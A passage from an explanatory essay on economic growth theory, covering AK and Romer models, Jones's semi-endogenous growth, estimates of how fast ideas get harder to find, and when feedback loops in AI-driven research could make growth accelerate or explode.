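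His criticism is decisive against the AK model as a theory of permanent growth, but weaker over shorter periods. If the exponent is 0.9, doubling the saving rate raises growth from zero to 4.5 percent, and growth is still about 2 percent a century later. For most practical purposes, it matters more whether the exponent is close to one than whether it is exactly one.

### Romer's version: knowledge as capital

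Paul Romer's *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986) also dropped diminishing returns, but its model goes further than AK. Its capital is knowledge, which firms create through research. Firms cannot keep all of this knowledge secret or patent it perfectly, so each firm's discoveries also help the others. Romer assumed that extra knowledge becomes more useful to the economy as a whole the more there is. In his examples, output depends on knowledge raised to a power above one.

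In Solow's example, an exponent above one led to infinite output. Romer avoided this by assuming that research has diminishing returns. The growth rate of knowledge rises with research spending per unit of existing knowledge but never exceeds a ceiling. If the ceiling is 3 percent a year, a formula of the kind Romer used gives knowledge growth of 1.5, 2.25 and 2.7 percent a year when research spending equals 3, 9 and 27 percent of the stock of knowledge. If the exponent on knowledge is 1.2, output growth can then approach but not exceed 3.6 percent a year.

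Growth in this model can therefore accelerate for a long time without a singularity, and the exponent in production need not have one exact value. The model instead requires an exact exponent in the research equation, and that exponent is again one, which means that firms that keep research spending in proportion to the stock of knowledge get the same percentage growth however much they already know. If discoveries became harder to make as knowledge accumulated, the ceiling on the growth rate would fall.

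Romer supported his model with historical estimates of output per hour worked in the country with the highest productivity at the time. Output per hour fell slightly in the Netherlands between 1700 and 1785, then grew by 0.5 percent a year in Britain up to 1820, by 1.4 percent there up to 1890, and by 2.3 percent in the United States between 1890 and 1979. These figures are evidence against a loop in which growth simply slows down. They do not show that private investment in knowledge caused growth to speed up, and the steady trend in American income per person since 1870 gives little sign that growth is still speeding up.

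### Estimates of the exponent

In *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth* (1992), Mankiw, David Romer and Weil tested the strength of the capital loop by comparing incomes across countries. If α is one third, a country whose investment share of output is 1 percent higher than another's should end up about 0.5 percent richer. In their sample of 98 countries between 1960 and 1985, the difference was about 1.4 percent. For physical capital alone to produce that difference, α would have to be about 0.6.

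The fit improved when they added human capital, measured by the share of the working-age population in secondary school. The estimated exponents were 0.31 for physical capital and 0.28 for human capital, and the model accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation in income. The exponents sum to 0.59, which gives a multiplier of about 2.4. On these estimates, doubling investment in machines eventually makes a country about two thirds richer, compared with 41 percent in the basic model, and then the extra growth stops.

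School enrolment is a crude measure, since it leaves out primary schools, universities and the quality of teaching. The method also assumes that countries with better technology do not invest more for that reason. If they do, the estimated effect of capital includes some of the effect of technology, and the true exponents are probably lower still, which would put their total even further below one. The estimates explain little about what makes technology advance worldwide, and Mankiw and colleagues allowed that models like Paul Romer's might explain it.

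Another test of the AK model is whether a permanent rise in investment raises growth permanently. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, estimated that such a rise affects growth for only eight to ten years. In the 15 rich countries he studied, investment rates had risen since the Second World War while growth had not. Ellen McGrattan replied in *A Defense of AK Growth Models* (1998) that the postwar period was too short to judge by. In data going back to the nineteenth century, she found that investment and growth rates moved together, with only short-lived departures.

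Her longer record deserves some weight, but the correlation also fits the Solow-Swan model, in which faster technical progress can raise both growth and investment by making new machines worth buying. Jones's estimate doesn't fully support Solow-Swan either, because even the basic model predicts that the effect fades more slowly than Jones found. The size of the exponents is stronger evidence against AK, since the estimates would have to be about 0.4 too low for the true values to be one.

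### If machines can replace workers

All these estimates come from economies in which machines need people. Solow's 1956 paper includes an example in which capital can replace labour fairly easily. As capital accumulates, output per unit of capital falls towards a floor instead of towards zero. Suppose the floor is 0.15 and depreciation is 5 percent a year. At the floor, a saving rate of 20 percent adds only 3 percent to the capital stock each year before depreciation, so growth eventually stops. A saving rate of 40 percent adds 6 percent even at the floor, so growth never falls below 1 percent a year.

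*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers machines that can do everything workers do. Output is then Y = A·K + B·L, where L is the number of workers and B is what each produces alone. Suppose A is one quarter, B·L is 1, the economy saves 40 percent of output, and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year. Starting from 8 units of capital, workers produce a third of output. Fifty years later they produce the same amount, but this is only about 2 percent of output. The economy is then almost a pure AK economy and grows by about 5 percent a year.

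Growth in this example does not accelerate, because A is constant. If the machines also improve by 2 percent a year, the growth rate of the self-building capital stock rises from 5 percent to about 15 percent after 35 years and 35 percent after 70. This growth rate has no upper limit, though output is finite at every date.

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) found that many standard models predict world growth above 30 percent a year once capital can substitute very well for labour. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls such forecasts a trivial consequence of the AK model's knife-edge assumption that the exponent on capital is exactly one, since they follow as soon as labour drops out of the equation. The forecasts do depend mostly on that assumption, but there is a reason for an exponent of one. If machines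 do all the work, a second identical set of factories and robots should produce as much as the first, unless it runs short of an input that nobody can copy.

Land and natural resources are the obvious candidates. Trammell and Korinek put these factors' share of income at no more than 5 percent, and a 5 percent share would leave an exponent of 0.95 on everything else. That restores the Solow-Swan model, so the loop levels off if technology stands still, but the multiplier is 20 instead of 1.5. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would eventually support output growth of 20 percent a year. Growth would approach that rate slowly, because with 5 percent depreciation the ratio of capital to output would take about 55 years to move halfway to its new level.

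## Research that builds on research: steady growth from diminishing returns

The Solow-Swan model does not explain why technology keeps improving. Research supplies much of the explanation. Researchers use earlier discoveries to make new ones, so ideas form a feedback loop of their own. Economists often describe this loop with the equation

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually infer from productivity, and dA/dt is the amount research adds to it per year. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that scales the rate of progress. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling it raises the rate by only 68 percent, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

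The last term, A^(1−β), is the feedback from existing ideas to new ones, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If β is zero, A drops out, and the same researchers achieve the same percentage improvement every year however much they already know. If β is 1, doubling the stock of ideas halves the growth rate that the same researchers achieve, so they add a constant amount each year.

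If the number of researchers is constant, this becomes the power-law equation with p = 1 − β. The growth rate then falls for any positive β, and the absolute yearly gains also shrink if β is above 1. But the number of researchers has grown enormously, which changes the outcome.

### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) starts from the premise that ideas, unlike machines and skills, are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. In one example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it also spends twice as long on the design and gets a 30-megabyte drive, doubling all its inputs triples the storage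 it sells.

A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program. Because ideas can be shared in this way, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, as Jones (2022) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*.

Romer's 1990 model has β = 0 and λ = 1, so the growth rate is proportional to research effort, which he measured by the number of researchers and their skills and training. He saw no sign in recent history that the opportunities for research were running out. Under his assumption, a permanent doubling of research effort permanently doubles the growth rate. If effort grows by 4 percent a year, the growth rate doubles about every 17 years, for example from 2 percent to 4 and then to 8.

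Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that nothing like this had happened. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, while productivity growth had not risen. Jones kept Romer's nonrival ideas but let β be positive. Economists call the resulting theory semi-endogenous because growth still comes from research inside the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on something outside the model, usually population growth.

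### Why growth settles at λn/β

Suppose research effort grows by n percent a year and the stock of ideas grows by g percent a year. The extra effort raises the growth rate of ideas by λn percent a year. But each idea found makes further ones harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by βg percent a year. The two effects cancel when λn = βg, so long-run growth is λn/β percent a year.

With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and effort growing by 4 percent a year, this gives growth of about 1.3 percent a year. An economy that starts at any other rate moves towards it. If productivity is growing by 4 percent, ideas get harder to find by 12.4 percent a year, far faster than effort rises, so growth slows. If productivity is growing by only 0.5 percent, ideas get harder to find by about 1.6 percent a year, more slowly than effort rises, so growth picks up. Diminishing returns thus keep growth steady here, and β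 does not need an exact value.

Growth stays steady only if research effort keeps rising. If the number of researchers stops growing, ideas at first still get harder to find by 4 percent a year, and nothing offsets this. After t years, growth has fallen from g to g/(1 + βgt), so it halves to about 0.65 percent in 25 years, halves again over the next 50, and again over the 100 after that. A century after the number of researchers stops growing, growth is 0.26 percent and productivity is 1.7 times what it was, compared with 3.6 times if effort had kept growing.

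A single large increase in research permanently raises the level of productivity but only temporarily raises its growth rate. If a government doubles the number of researchers overnight and the number then grows by 4 percent a year as before, productivity growth jumps from 1.3 to 2.6 percent a year. Half of that increase in the growth rate is gone after ten years. Eventually, productivity is 25 percent higher than it would have been and grows at the old rate.

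How quickly such a boost fades depends heavily on β. Jones takes an economy with long-run growth of 1 percent in which more research has temporarily raised growth to 2 percent. With β = 3, half of the extra growth disappears in 14 years. With β = 0.2, it takes 203 years, so people living through the boost could not easily tell it from a permanent one.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates β by comparing research effort with its results in many parts of the American economy. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, calculated as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. If β were zero, research productivity would stay constant.

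For the economy as a whole, they measured results by the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Research effort was 23 times as high in the 2000s as in the 1930s, yet productivity grew somewhat more slowly, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5.1 percent a year. Total factor productivity rose by about 1.6 percent a year, and the ratio of the two rates gives a β of about 3.1. With that β, a 1 percent improvement takes more than eight times as much research after productivity has doubled as it did before.

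The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. Even so, β is only about 0.2, because chips improved so much over the same period. Each doubling of density made the next one about 15 percent harder. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell quickly because demand for better chips drew in so many researchers, who used up the easier improvements sooner.

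| Area | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
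| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Each crop has two figures, one counting only research on the seeds themselves and the other also counting research on protecting crops. On the wider count, research on cotton became more productive, the one exception in the table. There is no comparable β for medicine, but Bloom and colleagues' 2017 draft reports that research productivity fell by 0.6 to 10.1 percent a year for cancer and heart disease, depending on the disease and on whether effort is measured by publications or clinical trials. Research productivity also fell in more than 85 percent of the listed firms sampled. The firms' figures are the weakest evidence, since sales can change for many reasons besides research.

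The estimate of 3.1 for the whole economy is also less exact than it looks. It was 3.4 in the 2017 draft, and it falls to 2.5 or 2.6 with the other wage measures in the online appendix by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019). If effort grows by 4 percent a year, this range implies long-run growth of 1.2 to 1.6 percent.

All of these figures assume that λ is 1. If λ is 0.75, effective research effort has grown more slowly than the number of researchers, and the estimate of β falls by roughly a quarter. Long-run growth depends on λ/β, which hardly changes, so the ratio matters more for forecasting long-run growth than either number alone.

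More seriously, the growing stock of ideas may not have caused the fall in research productivity at all. Bloom and colleagues point out that firms may have shifted towards research that protects their market position, or that cuts in publicly funded basic science may have held back other researchers. If so, the true β is lower. But these explanations are unlikely to account for most of the fall, because it was 41-fold and they would have to apply to wheat as well as semiconductors.

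### More products, constant additions and combinations

Several economists have explained the same record without Jones's conclusion that long-run growth depends on a growing population. One explanation is that the extra researchers have spread over more products. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, gives the example of contraceptives. More kinds of contraceptive make the average consumer better off, but if each kind needs its own research, a larger market can support more total research without faster growth. β can then be zero for each product. If the population doubles, so does the number of products, and each product has the same number of researchers as before.

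This theory is attractive because it allows growth to continue with a constant population and a research subsidy to raise growth permanently. When economists fitted both theories to American data, this one explained past growth about as well as Jones's did and predicted later productivity growth better.

Models that spread research across a growing number of products have a weakness, which Jones (1998) showed in *Growth*. They need two exponents to take exact values, so that ideas for each product don't get harder to find and the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. If products multiply more slowly than people, the research team behind each product keeps expanding and growth accelerates. If they multiply faster, the teams shrink, and long-run growth depends on population growth after all.

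Bloom and colleagues studied individual crops and computer chips partly to test this theory, which predicts that research productivity stays constant within each product. It fell almost everywhere they looked. They acknowledge that the theory might still be right if all the additional research went into improving existing products, while a constant number of researchers kept inventing new ones as successfully as before. But no growth model they knew of would produce that pattern in a growing population, so this possibility does not seem very important.

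Another objection is that Bloom and colleagues assume progress should be exponential. They count an idea as a percentage improvement, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" An essay published by the OECD gives a simplified example from farming, in which constant research effort adds the same amount to crop yields each year. If a field yields 100 bushels and gains 1.5 a year, its yield grows by 1.5 percent, but at 150 bushels the same gain is only 1 percent. Ideas have become harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' definition, even though researchers are adding as many bushels each year as before.

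Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, makes a broader version of this argument. He finds that over long periods, a straight line fits total factor productivity in rich countries better than an exponential curve does, with rare jumps in the size of the yearly gain. In his view, new ideas add to existing knowledge rather than multiplying it. Growth rates should then fall gradually, even if nothing has gone wrong with research.

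Constant gains from constant effort correspond to β = 1, so Philippon and Jones can agree that feedback does not accelerate growth. They differ over research effort, which has risen 23-fold in the United States. A straight line for productivity shows only what research has produced. If the yearly gains stayed the same size while effort multiplied, later gains took far more work than earlier ones. Jones concludes from the estimate of β, about 3, that even absolute improvements have become harder to achieve. The additive view may therefore describe the path of productivity well but understate how much harder research has become.

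Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard University, began with the opposite worry, that ideas might multiply too fast. In his 1998 model of recombinant growth, people create new ideas by combining pairs of old ones. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make almost half a million. If every pair quickly became a working idea, growth would be faster than exponential.

Developing each combination, however, takes time and money. Possible combinations soon outnumber those anybody can afford to try, and growth then depends on how much of its output a society spends on trying them. Weitzman gets steady growth from an extremely strong loop because a slower process limits it. His result also requires the cost of developing an idea to settle at a constant level. If good combinations become rarer as people use up the obvious ones, that cost rises and the model behaves more like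 Jones's. The model explains why running out of combinations is unlikely to limit growth, but the evidence on research effort suggests that useful ones have become more expensive to find.

### When research effort stops growing

Research effort in America has risen more because a growing share of people work in research than because the population has grown. Jones roughly broke down the growth in American income per person since 1950, which averaged about 2 percent a year. Longer education contributed 0.5 percentage points, and a larger share of people in work added 0.2. Another 0.3 came from putting people and capital to better use, for example as employers discriminated less against women and Black Americans. The rising share of people in research contributed 0.7, and population growth contributed 0.3.

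All of these except population growth must end at some point, because years of schooling and the share of workers in research cannot rise forever. Jones concludes that growth could eventually fall from 2 percent to about 0.3 percent. He splits the last two contributions by assuming a value for the strength of increasing returns, so 0.3 is a guess at the order of magnitude. He thinks the temporary sources might last another 50 or 100 years, but some are already weakening. American research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. If that slowdown were permanent, long-run growth in the model would fall by more than a third.

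Population growth may not last either. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. Between 2015 and 2020, women had an average of 1.7 children in China and in high-income countries as a group, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

Jones calls the result of a shrinking population the "empty planet". Suppose productivity is growing by 1.3 percent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1 as before, when the number of researchers starts to fall by 1 percent a year. Productivity will be 1.5 times as high after a century, but it will never rise above about 1.7 times its starting level. That limit is the level a constant workforce would reach in a century, because a workforce that shrinks by 1 percent a year will do as much research in all future years as today's workforce could do in 100 years.

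Romer's assumption, β = 0, also leads to a limit, though a higher one, at about 3.6 times the starting level. In both models, living standards stop rising while the population dwindles.

The world is still far from running out of potential researchers, though. Jones counts fewer than 10 million researchers among more than 7 billion people. Women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and many talented people in China, India and poorer countries have never had the chance to do research. He estimates that having three times as many researchers would eventually raise income per person by 44 percent, and seven times as many by 91 percent. These large level effects could offset a falling population for a long time. He also considers the possibility that machines take over the search for ideas, in which case the number of researchers would no longer depend on the number of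 people.

### Must a self-improving system flatline or explode?

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system to flatline or explode, arguing that only exactly tuned diminishing returns would let it grow at a moderate pace. Jones's model is a good test of this argument. In the following table, λ is 1, and research effort grows by 4 percent a year until it stops growing.

| β | Growth while effort rises | Growth a century after effort stops rising | Stock after that century |
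|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 3,125 times as large |
| 0.5 | 8% | 1.6% | 25 times as large |
| 1 | 4% | 0.8% | 5 times as large |
| 3.1 | 1.3% | 0.26% | 1.7 times as large |
| 6 | 0.67% | 0.13% | 1.3 times as large |

While effort rises, growth is steady for every β in the table, from easy research to very hard research, so steady growth does not depend on an exact value of β. When effort stops rising, growth slows in every row but never reaches zero. "Flatline" might be a fair description of the last two rows, but not of the first, where the stock grows 3,125-fold in a century even as growth slows.

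Yudkowsky could reply that human researchers come from outside the loop, whereas a self-improving AI does its own research. If nothing outside the loop grows, and a 1 percent rise in A increases research effort by m percent, then the growth rate is proportional to A^(λm − β) and the strength of the loop is λm/β. In this case, Yudkowsky was right that steady exponential growth requires a strength of exactly one.

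Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach the same threshold for AI research with a more general method that adds up all the feedback loops in a system. They also say that a machine able to design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, since ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines improve. Many people have assumed otherwise, including the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" set one off.

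The width of the gap between flatlining and exploding growth depends on the period considered. Let β be 3.1 and λ be 1, and let growth start at 5 percent a year. If m is 4, the stock becomes infinite after 22 years. If m is 2, growth falls below 1 percent within a century. For growth to stay between 2 and 10 percent throughout the century, m has to lie between 2.8 and 3.2. That range is narrow, though much wider than a single point, and it shrinks as the loop speeds up. If growth starts at 100 percent a year, the same values of m keep it within the corresponding range, from 40 to 200 percent, for only five years. Yudkowsky was thinking of AI that would improve within weeks or hours, and his argument is much stronger for a loop that fast than for an economy.

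This analysis still assumes the exponents stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues note that a loop can pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it, which they call a growth spurt. A system could then grow very quickly for several years without exploding or stalling.

The argument also fails if the loop produces only part of the research effort. Suppose the number of researchers grows by n percent a year for outside reasons, while better technology makes each of them more effective, so that total effort is their number multiplied by A^m. As long as the strength of the loop, x, is below one, growth settles at λn/(β − λm), which is the earlier rate, λn/β, multiplied by 1/(1 − x). This multiplier has the same form as the one for capital, but it applies to the growth rate. With n at 4 percent and β at 3.1, long-run growth is 1.3 percent without the loop, 2.6 percent if its strength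 is 0.5, and about 13 percent if its strength is 0.9. These rates stay steady for as long as the outside supply of researchers keeps growing.

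## Several factors that reinforce one another

In 2008, Hanson made a claim about loops in which several factors, such as transport, markets and specialised trades, each promote the next. The capital and ideas loops mostly had a single stock that fed itself. When a loop runs through two or more stocks, each has its own diminishing returns, and the stocks' positive effects on one another have to outweigh those diminishing returns combined.

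Consider two technologies, software (S) and hardware (H), with a constant number of researchers working on each:

dS/dt = S^(1−βS)·H^φS

dH/dt = H^(1−βH)·S^φH

Each technology has its own β, and φS and φH are spillovers. If φS is 0.5, for example, a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up software progress by about half a percent.

### When two technologies accelerate

The growth rate of software is H^φS divided by S^βS. Hardware plays the role that research effort has in Jones's model, so if hardware grows at a constant rate, software growth settles at φS/βS times that rate. Hardware growth likewise settles at φH/βH times the growth rate of software. One trip round the loop multiplies the growth rate by the loop strength, (φS/βS)·(φH/βH). With positive βs, growth accelerates in the long run only if the loop strength exceeds one, that is, if φS·φH is greater than βS·βH.

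Let βH be 0.2, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for chip density, and let βS be 1, a value chosen only for illustration. If both spillovers are 0.4, their product is 0.16, which is less than the 0.2 obtained by multiplying βH and βS. Software then grows 0.4 times as fast as hardware, and this software growth supports hardware growth at twice its own rate. A trip round the loop therefore returns 80 percent of the initial growth, a loop strength of 0.8. If both spillovers are 0.5, their product is 0.25 and the loop strength is 1.25.

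The following table gives the yearly growth rates when both technologies start at 5 percent.

| Year | Software, spillovers of 0.4 | Hardware, spillovers of 0.4 | Software, spillovers of 0.5 | Hardware, spillovers of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 2.7% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 5.2% | 11% |
| 400 | 1.6% | 3.7% | 20% | 43% |

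With the stronger spillovers, both stocks become infinite in about year 470. Growth fades with the weaker ones, but the feedback still has a large effect. After a century, hardware is about 260 times as good as at the start and software about 20 times. Without any spillovers, the same researchers would have made hardware only 32 times as good and software six times.

Growth rates in the early decades are misleading in both cases. Hardware's growth rate rises for about 42 years before it starts to fall in the loop that fails, while software's falls for about 48 years before it starts to rise in the loop that succeeds. This is because the two technologies start at the same growth rate, but the loop pushes hardware to grow more than twice as fast as software. Until their growth rates reach that ratio, neither is a good indicator of the loop's strength.

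### Longer rings

The same reasoning applies to a ring of any length. Each technology passes growth on to the next at a rate of φ/β, and the loop strength is the product of these ratios. Growth accelerates only if the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the βs.

Suppose three technologies have βs of 0.5, 1 and 2, which multiply to 1. Spillovers of 0.5, 0.5 and 4.2 multiply to 1.05, just above the required 1, so one very strong link can make up for two weak ones. But no link can make up for a missing one, because a spillover of zero makes the product zero. The number of links doesn't matter in itself. Ten links with ratios of 1.05 give a loop strength of 1.63, and ten with ratios of 0.95 give 0.60. Hanson still had reason to stress short cycles, because each extra link usually adds a delay.

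His exact claim is that even when every factor in a ring has a positive spillover on the next, growth will slow down if the product is too small.

### Webs of technologies and the eigenvalue condition

Technologies rarely form a simple loop in which each one helps only the next. Chips help medicine, software and chip-making itself, and each of these draws on several others. Economists have studied growth with several accumulating stocks for decades. In *Non-scale Models of Economic Growth*, Eicher and Turnovsky (1999) derived general conditions for steady growth that does not depend on the size of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extended Jones's model of research to a network of sectors and asked when growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential.

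Their condition uses a matrix of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage by which progress in the row's technology speeds up when the stock of the column's technology rises by 1 percent. For the software and hardware loop with spillovers of 0.5, the software row contains 0 and 0.5, and the hardware row contains 0.5 and 0.8. The 0 and the 0.8 are the effects of each stock on its own progress, 1 − βS and 1 − βH.

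Suppose that hardware improves by 1 percent and software by 0.48 percent. Hardware progress speeds up by 0.8 percent because of hardware and 0.24 percent because of software, or 1.04 percent in all. Software progress speeds up by 0.5 percent, which is also 1.04 times software's own improvement. This shared multiple is called an eigenvalue of the matrix. Since it is above one, progress rises by a larger percentage than the stocks do, and growth rates go up. With spillovers of 0.4, the mix that gives both technologies the same multiple is 1 percent to 0.41 percent. The multiple is then 0.97, so growth rates go down.

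The largest eigenvalue thus plays the same role as the exponent p in the equation for a single stock. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above one, regardless of how many technologies there are or how complex their links are.

In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2021) applied the knife-edge case to a network of fields instead of a single stock of knowledge. They assumed that the exponents on all the knowledge a field draws on, including its own, sum to one. If knowledge doubles in every field, each field produces twice as many innovations a year, so growth rates stay the same. This assumption suited their purpose of finding the best way to divide scientists between fields, but it rules out both acceleration and slowdown.

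Liu and Ma's evidence from patents is more useful here. They traced citations among more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent authorities, and used changes in the tax treatment of research to separate spillovers from trends that affect many fields at once. A field's patenting rose after more innovation in the fields it cites, but not in the fields that cite it. So spillovers between technologies are real, and they run from the cited field to the citing one. The study doesn't show how strong they are in total, because it measured each link as a share of citations, and shares add up to one whether the spillovers are large or small.

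Davidson and colleagues did not impose that restriction. In their model, automating research strengthens feedback in two ways: better technology in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. When people do all the research, better software does not create more researchers, but once AI does some of it, software that runs 1 percent more efficiently provides 1 percent more AI labour on the same computers.

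In the software and hardware example, automating part of research can bring a failing loop to the threshold. Suppose both spillovers are 0.4, so the loop fails, and AI then takes over part of software research, so that 1 percent more AI labour raises total research effort by 0.2 percent. If λ is 1, software's net diminishing returns fall from 1 to 0.8. The product of the two drags falls from 0.20 to 0.16, which equals the product of the spillovers, so any further automation would push the loop over the threshold. This calculation leaves out the extra AI labour that better hardware would provide, which would also help the loop cross the threshold.

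### Multiply along each path, then add the paths

Some factors in a loop follow directly from something else, rather than building up over time as stocks do. For example, a more efficient training method immediately makes it possible to train a more capable AI system with the same computing power. In such cases, a simpler rule replaces the eigenvalue. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path that leads from a technology back to its own progress, then add the results. Growth accelerates if the total is above one.

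In their basic model, algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability, affects its own progress along two paths. The direct path reflects how earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. On the indirect path, greater efficiency makes AI systems more capable, which speeds up research. Suppose, for illustration, that the elasticity along the direct path is 0.4. On the indirect path, 1 percent more efficiency raises capabilities by 0.8 percent, and 1 percent more capability speeds up progress by 0.5 percent, so this path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total is 0.8, and growth slows. If AI became twice as useful in research, the indirect path would contribute 0.8, the total would rise to 1.2, and growth would accelerate.

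The rule agrees with the earlier definition of loop strength. A direct elasticity of 0.4 means β is 0.6. The path through AI capabilities has a strength of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, in the first case and 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, in the second.

The strength of a path that runs through another stock also depends on how that stock responds over time and on its own diminishing returns. In the software and hardware loop, 1 percent better software speeds up hardware progress by 0.5 percent and eventually raises the level of hardware by φH/βH, or 2.5 percent. Hardware's spillover to software is 0.5, so the strength of the full path back to software is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Multiplying the two spillovers alone would give 0.25 and wrongly suggest that the loop is far too weak.

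### Capital that pays for ideas, and ideas that pay for capital

Commenting on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky's model was "extremely stark" and left out items that even the simplest growth models usually include. Capital is the most obvious omission. Aghion, Jones and Jones include it in a 2019 chapter on AI and economic growth, which joins the capital loop to the ideas loop.

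Suppose machines do all the research, output pays for the machines, and the number of workers in the rest of the economy is constant. With the number of workers left out, output is A·K^α, and people invest a constant share of it:

dK/dt = s·A·K^α

dA/dt = δ·K^λ·A^(1−β)

Here s is the saving rate, and K replaces human researchers in the second equation. If technology rises by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent, investment rises with it, and the extra capital raises output further. Capital rises by 1/(1 − α) percent in total, which is the multiplier from the Solow-Swan model. The extra capital raises the flow of ideas by λ/(1 − α) percent. Since ideas get harder to find, this eventually raises technology by λ/[β(1 − α)] percent. Growth accelerates only if that is more than the original 1 percent, so λ/(1 − α) must be greater than β.

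With λ = 1 and α = 1/3, the left-hand side is 1.5. For the American economy as a whole, β is about 3.1, so the loop strength is 1.5/3.1, or 0.48. Each 1 percent gain in technology leads to a further gain of about half a percent, then a quarter, and so on. The loop nearly doubles the eventual effect of any improvement in research methods, but it does not sustain growth, let alone speed it up. If we ignore depreciation, long-run output rises in proportion to time to the power of 2.84. An economy on that path growing at 5 percent a year would slow to 2.5 percent after another 57 years.

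This example is a good test of the intuition that such loops must accelerate, because its assumptions favour acceleration. Machines have replaced every human researcher, no research task holds up the others, and every increase in output pays for more research machines. Growth still slows down, even though capital and ideas reinforce each other at every step.

Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, proves the condition by measuring capital as K^(1−α) and ideas as A^β. On these scales, each stock's own diminishing returns disappear from its equation, and its yearly gain depends only on the other stock, apart from depreciation. The other stock is raised to the power λ/(1 − α) in one equation and 1/β in the other, and the product of these exponents is the loop strength. If the product is above one, the stocks reach infinity at a finite date. With the American figures, the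 rescaled stock of ideas eventually follows the single-stock equation with p at about 0.79.

The 2019 chapter stated the condition correctly, but Philip Trammell found that a step in its proof was wrong and supplied a correct one. Jones suspected that a shorter proof existed and used the problem to test AI models until ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found one in December 2025. The same proof shows that depreciation does not change the threshold, because depreciation removes a fixed proportion of the capital stock, and feedback that is stronger than proportional eventually outgrows that loss.

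The result depends heavily on β. If ideas got harder to find as slowly as they do for chip density (β = 0.2), the loop strength would be 7.5. The result also depends on α, which rises in the model as machines take over more tasks outside research. With β at 3.1, α has to exceed 0.68, about twice its usual value, for growth to accelerate. At α = 2/3, the loop strength is 0.97, just short of the threshold.

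Aghion and colleagues point out that growth could accelerate before machines can do everything. If machines do a share m of research tasks, λ is multiplied by m. In their example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research. With β at 0.5, λ at 1 and output proportional to technology, the loop strength is 2, so growth accelerates. With β at 3.1, the loop strength would be only 0.32. The example assumes that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work at a constant rate. When tasks are harder to substitute for one another, Aghion and colleagues find that machines would have to do all of them for growth to accelerate.

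### Loops that are too weak alone

The condition can also favour acceleration. With spillovers of 0.5, software research and hardware research would each slow down alone, but together they accelerate. Two loops can combine in a similar way if they share a stock. Suppose software and chips form one loop, software and robots form another, and each loop has a strength of 0.6. Either loop would fade by itself. Because both run through software, their effects on it add up to 1.2, and growth accelerates. If the loops were not linked, each would stay at 0.6.

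AI development has several overlapping loops of this kind. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lists three, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, and, with the help of robots, builds more chips. All three feed back into AI, so measuring only one gives little evidence of whether the whole system is above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues work out how to add some of these loops. In their fuller model, more capable AI raises output, which pays for computing power and data. They get three terms, and growth accelerates if the sum exceeds one:

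- The research loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and AI finds better algorithms.
- The loop through training, in which output pays for more computing power and data to train AI.
- The loop through research computing, in which output pays for more experiments and for running more AI researchers.

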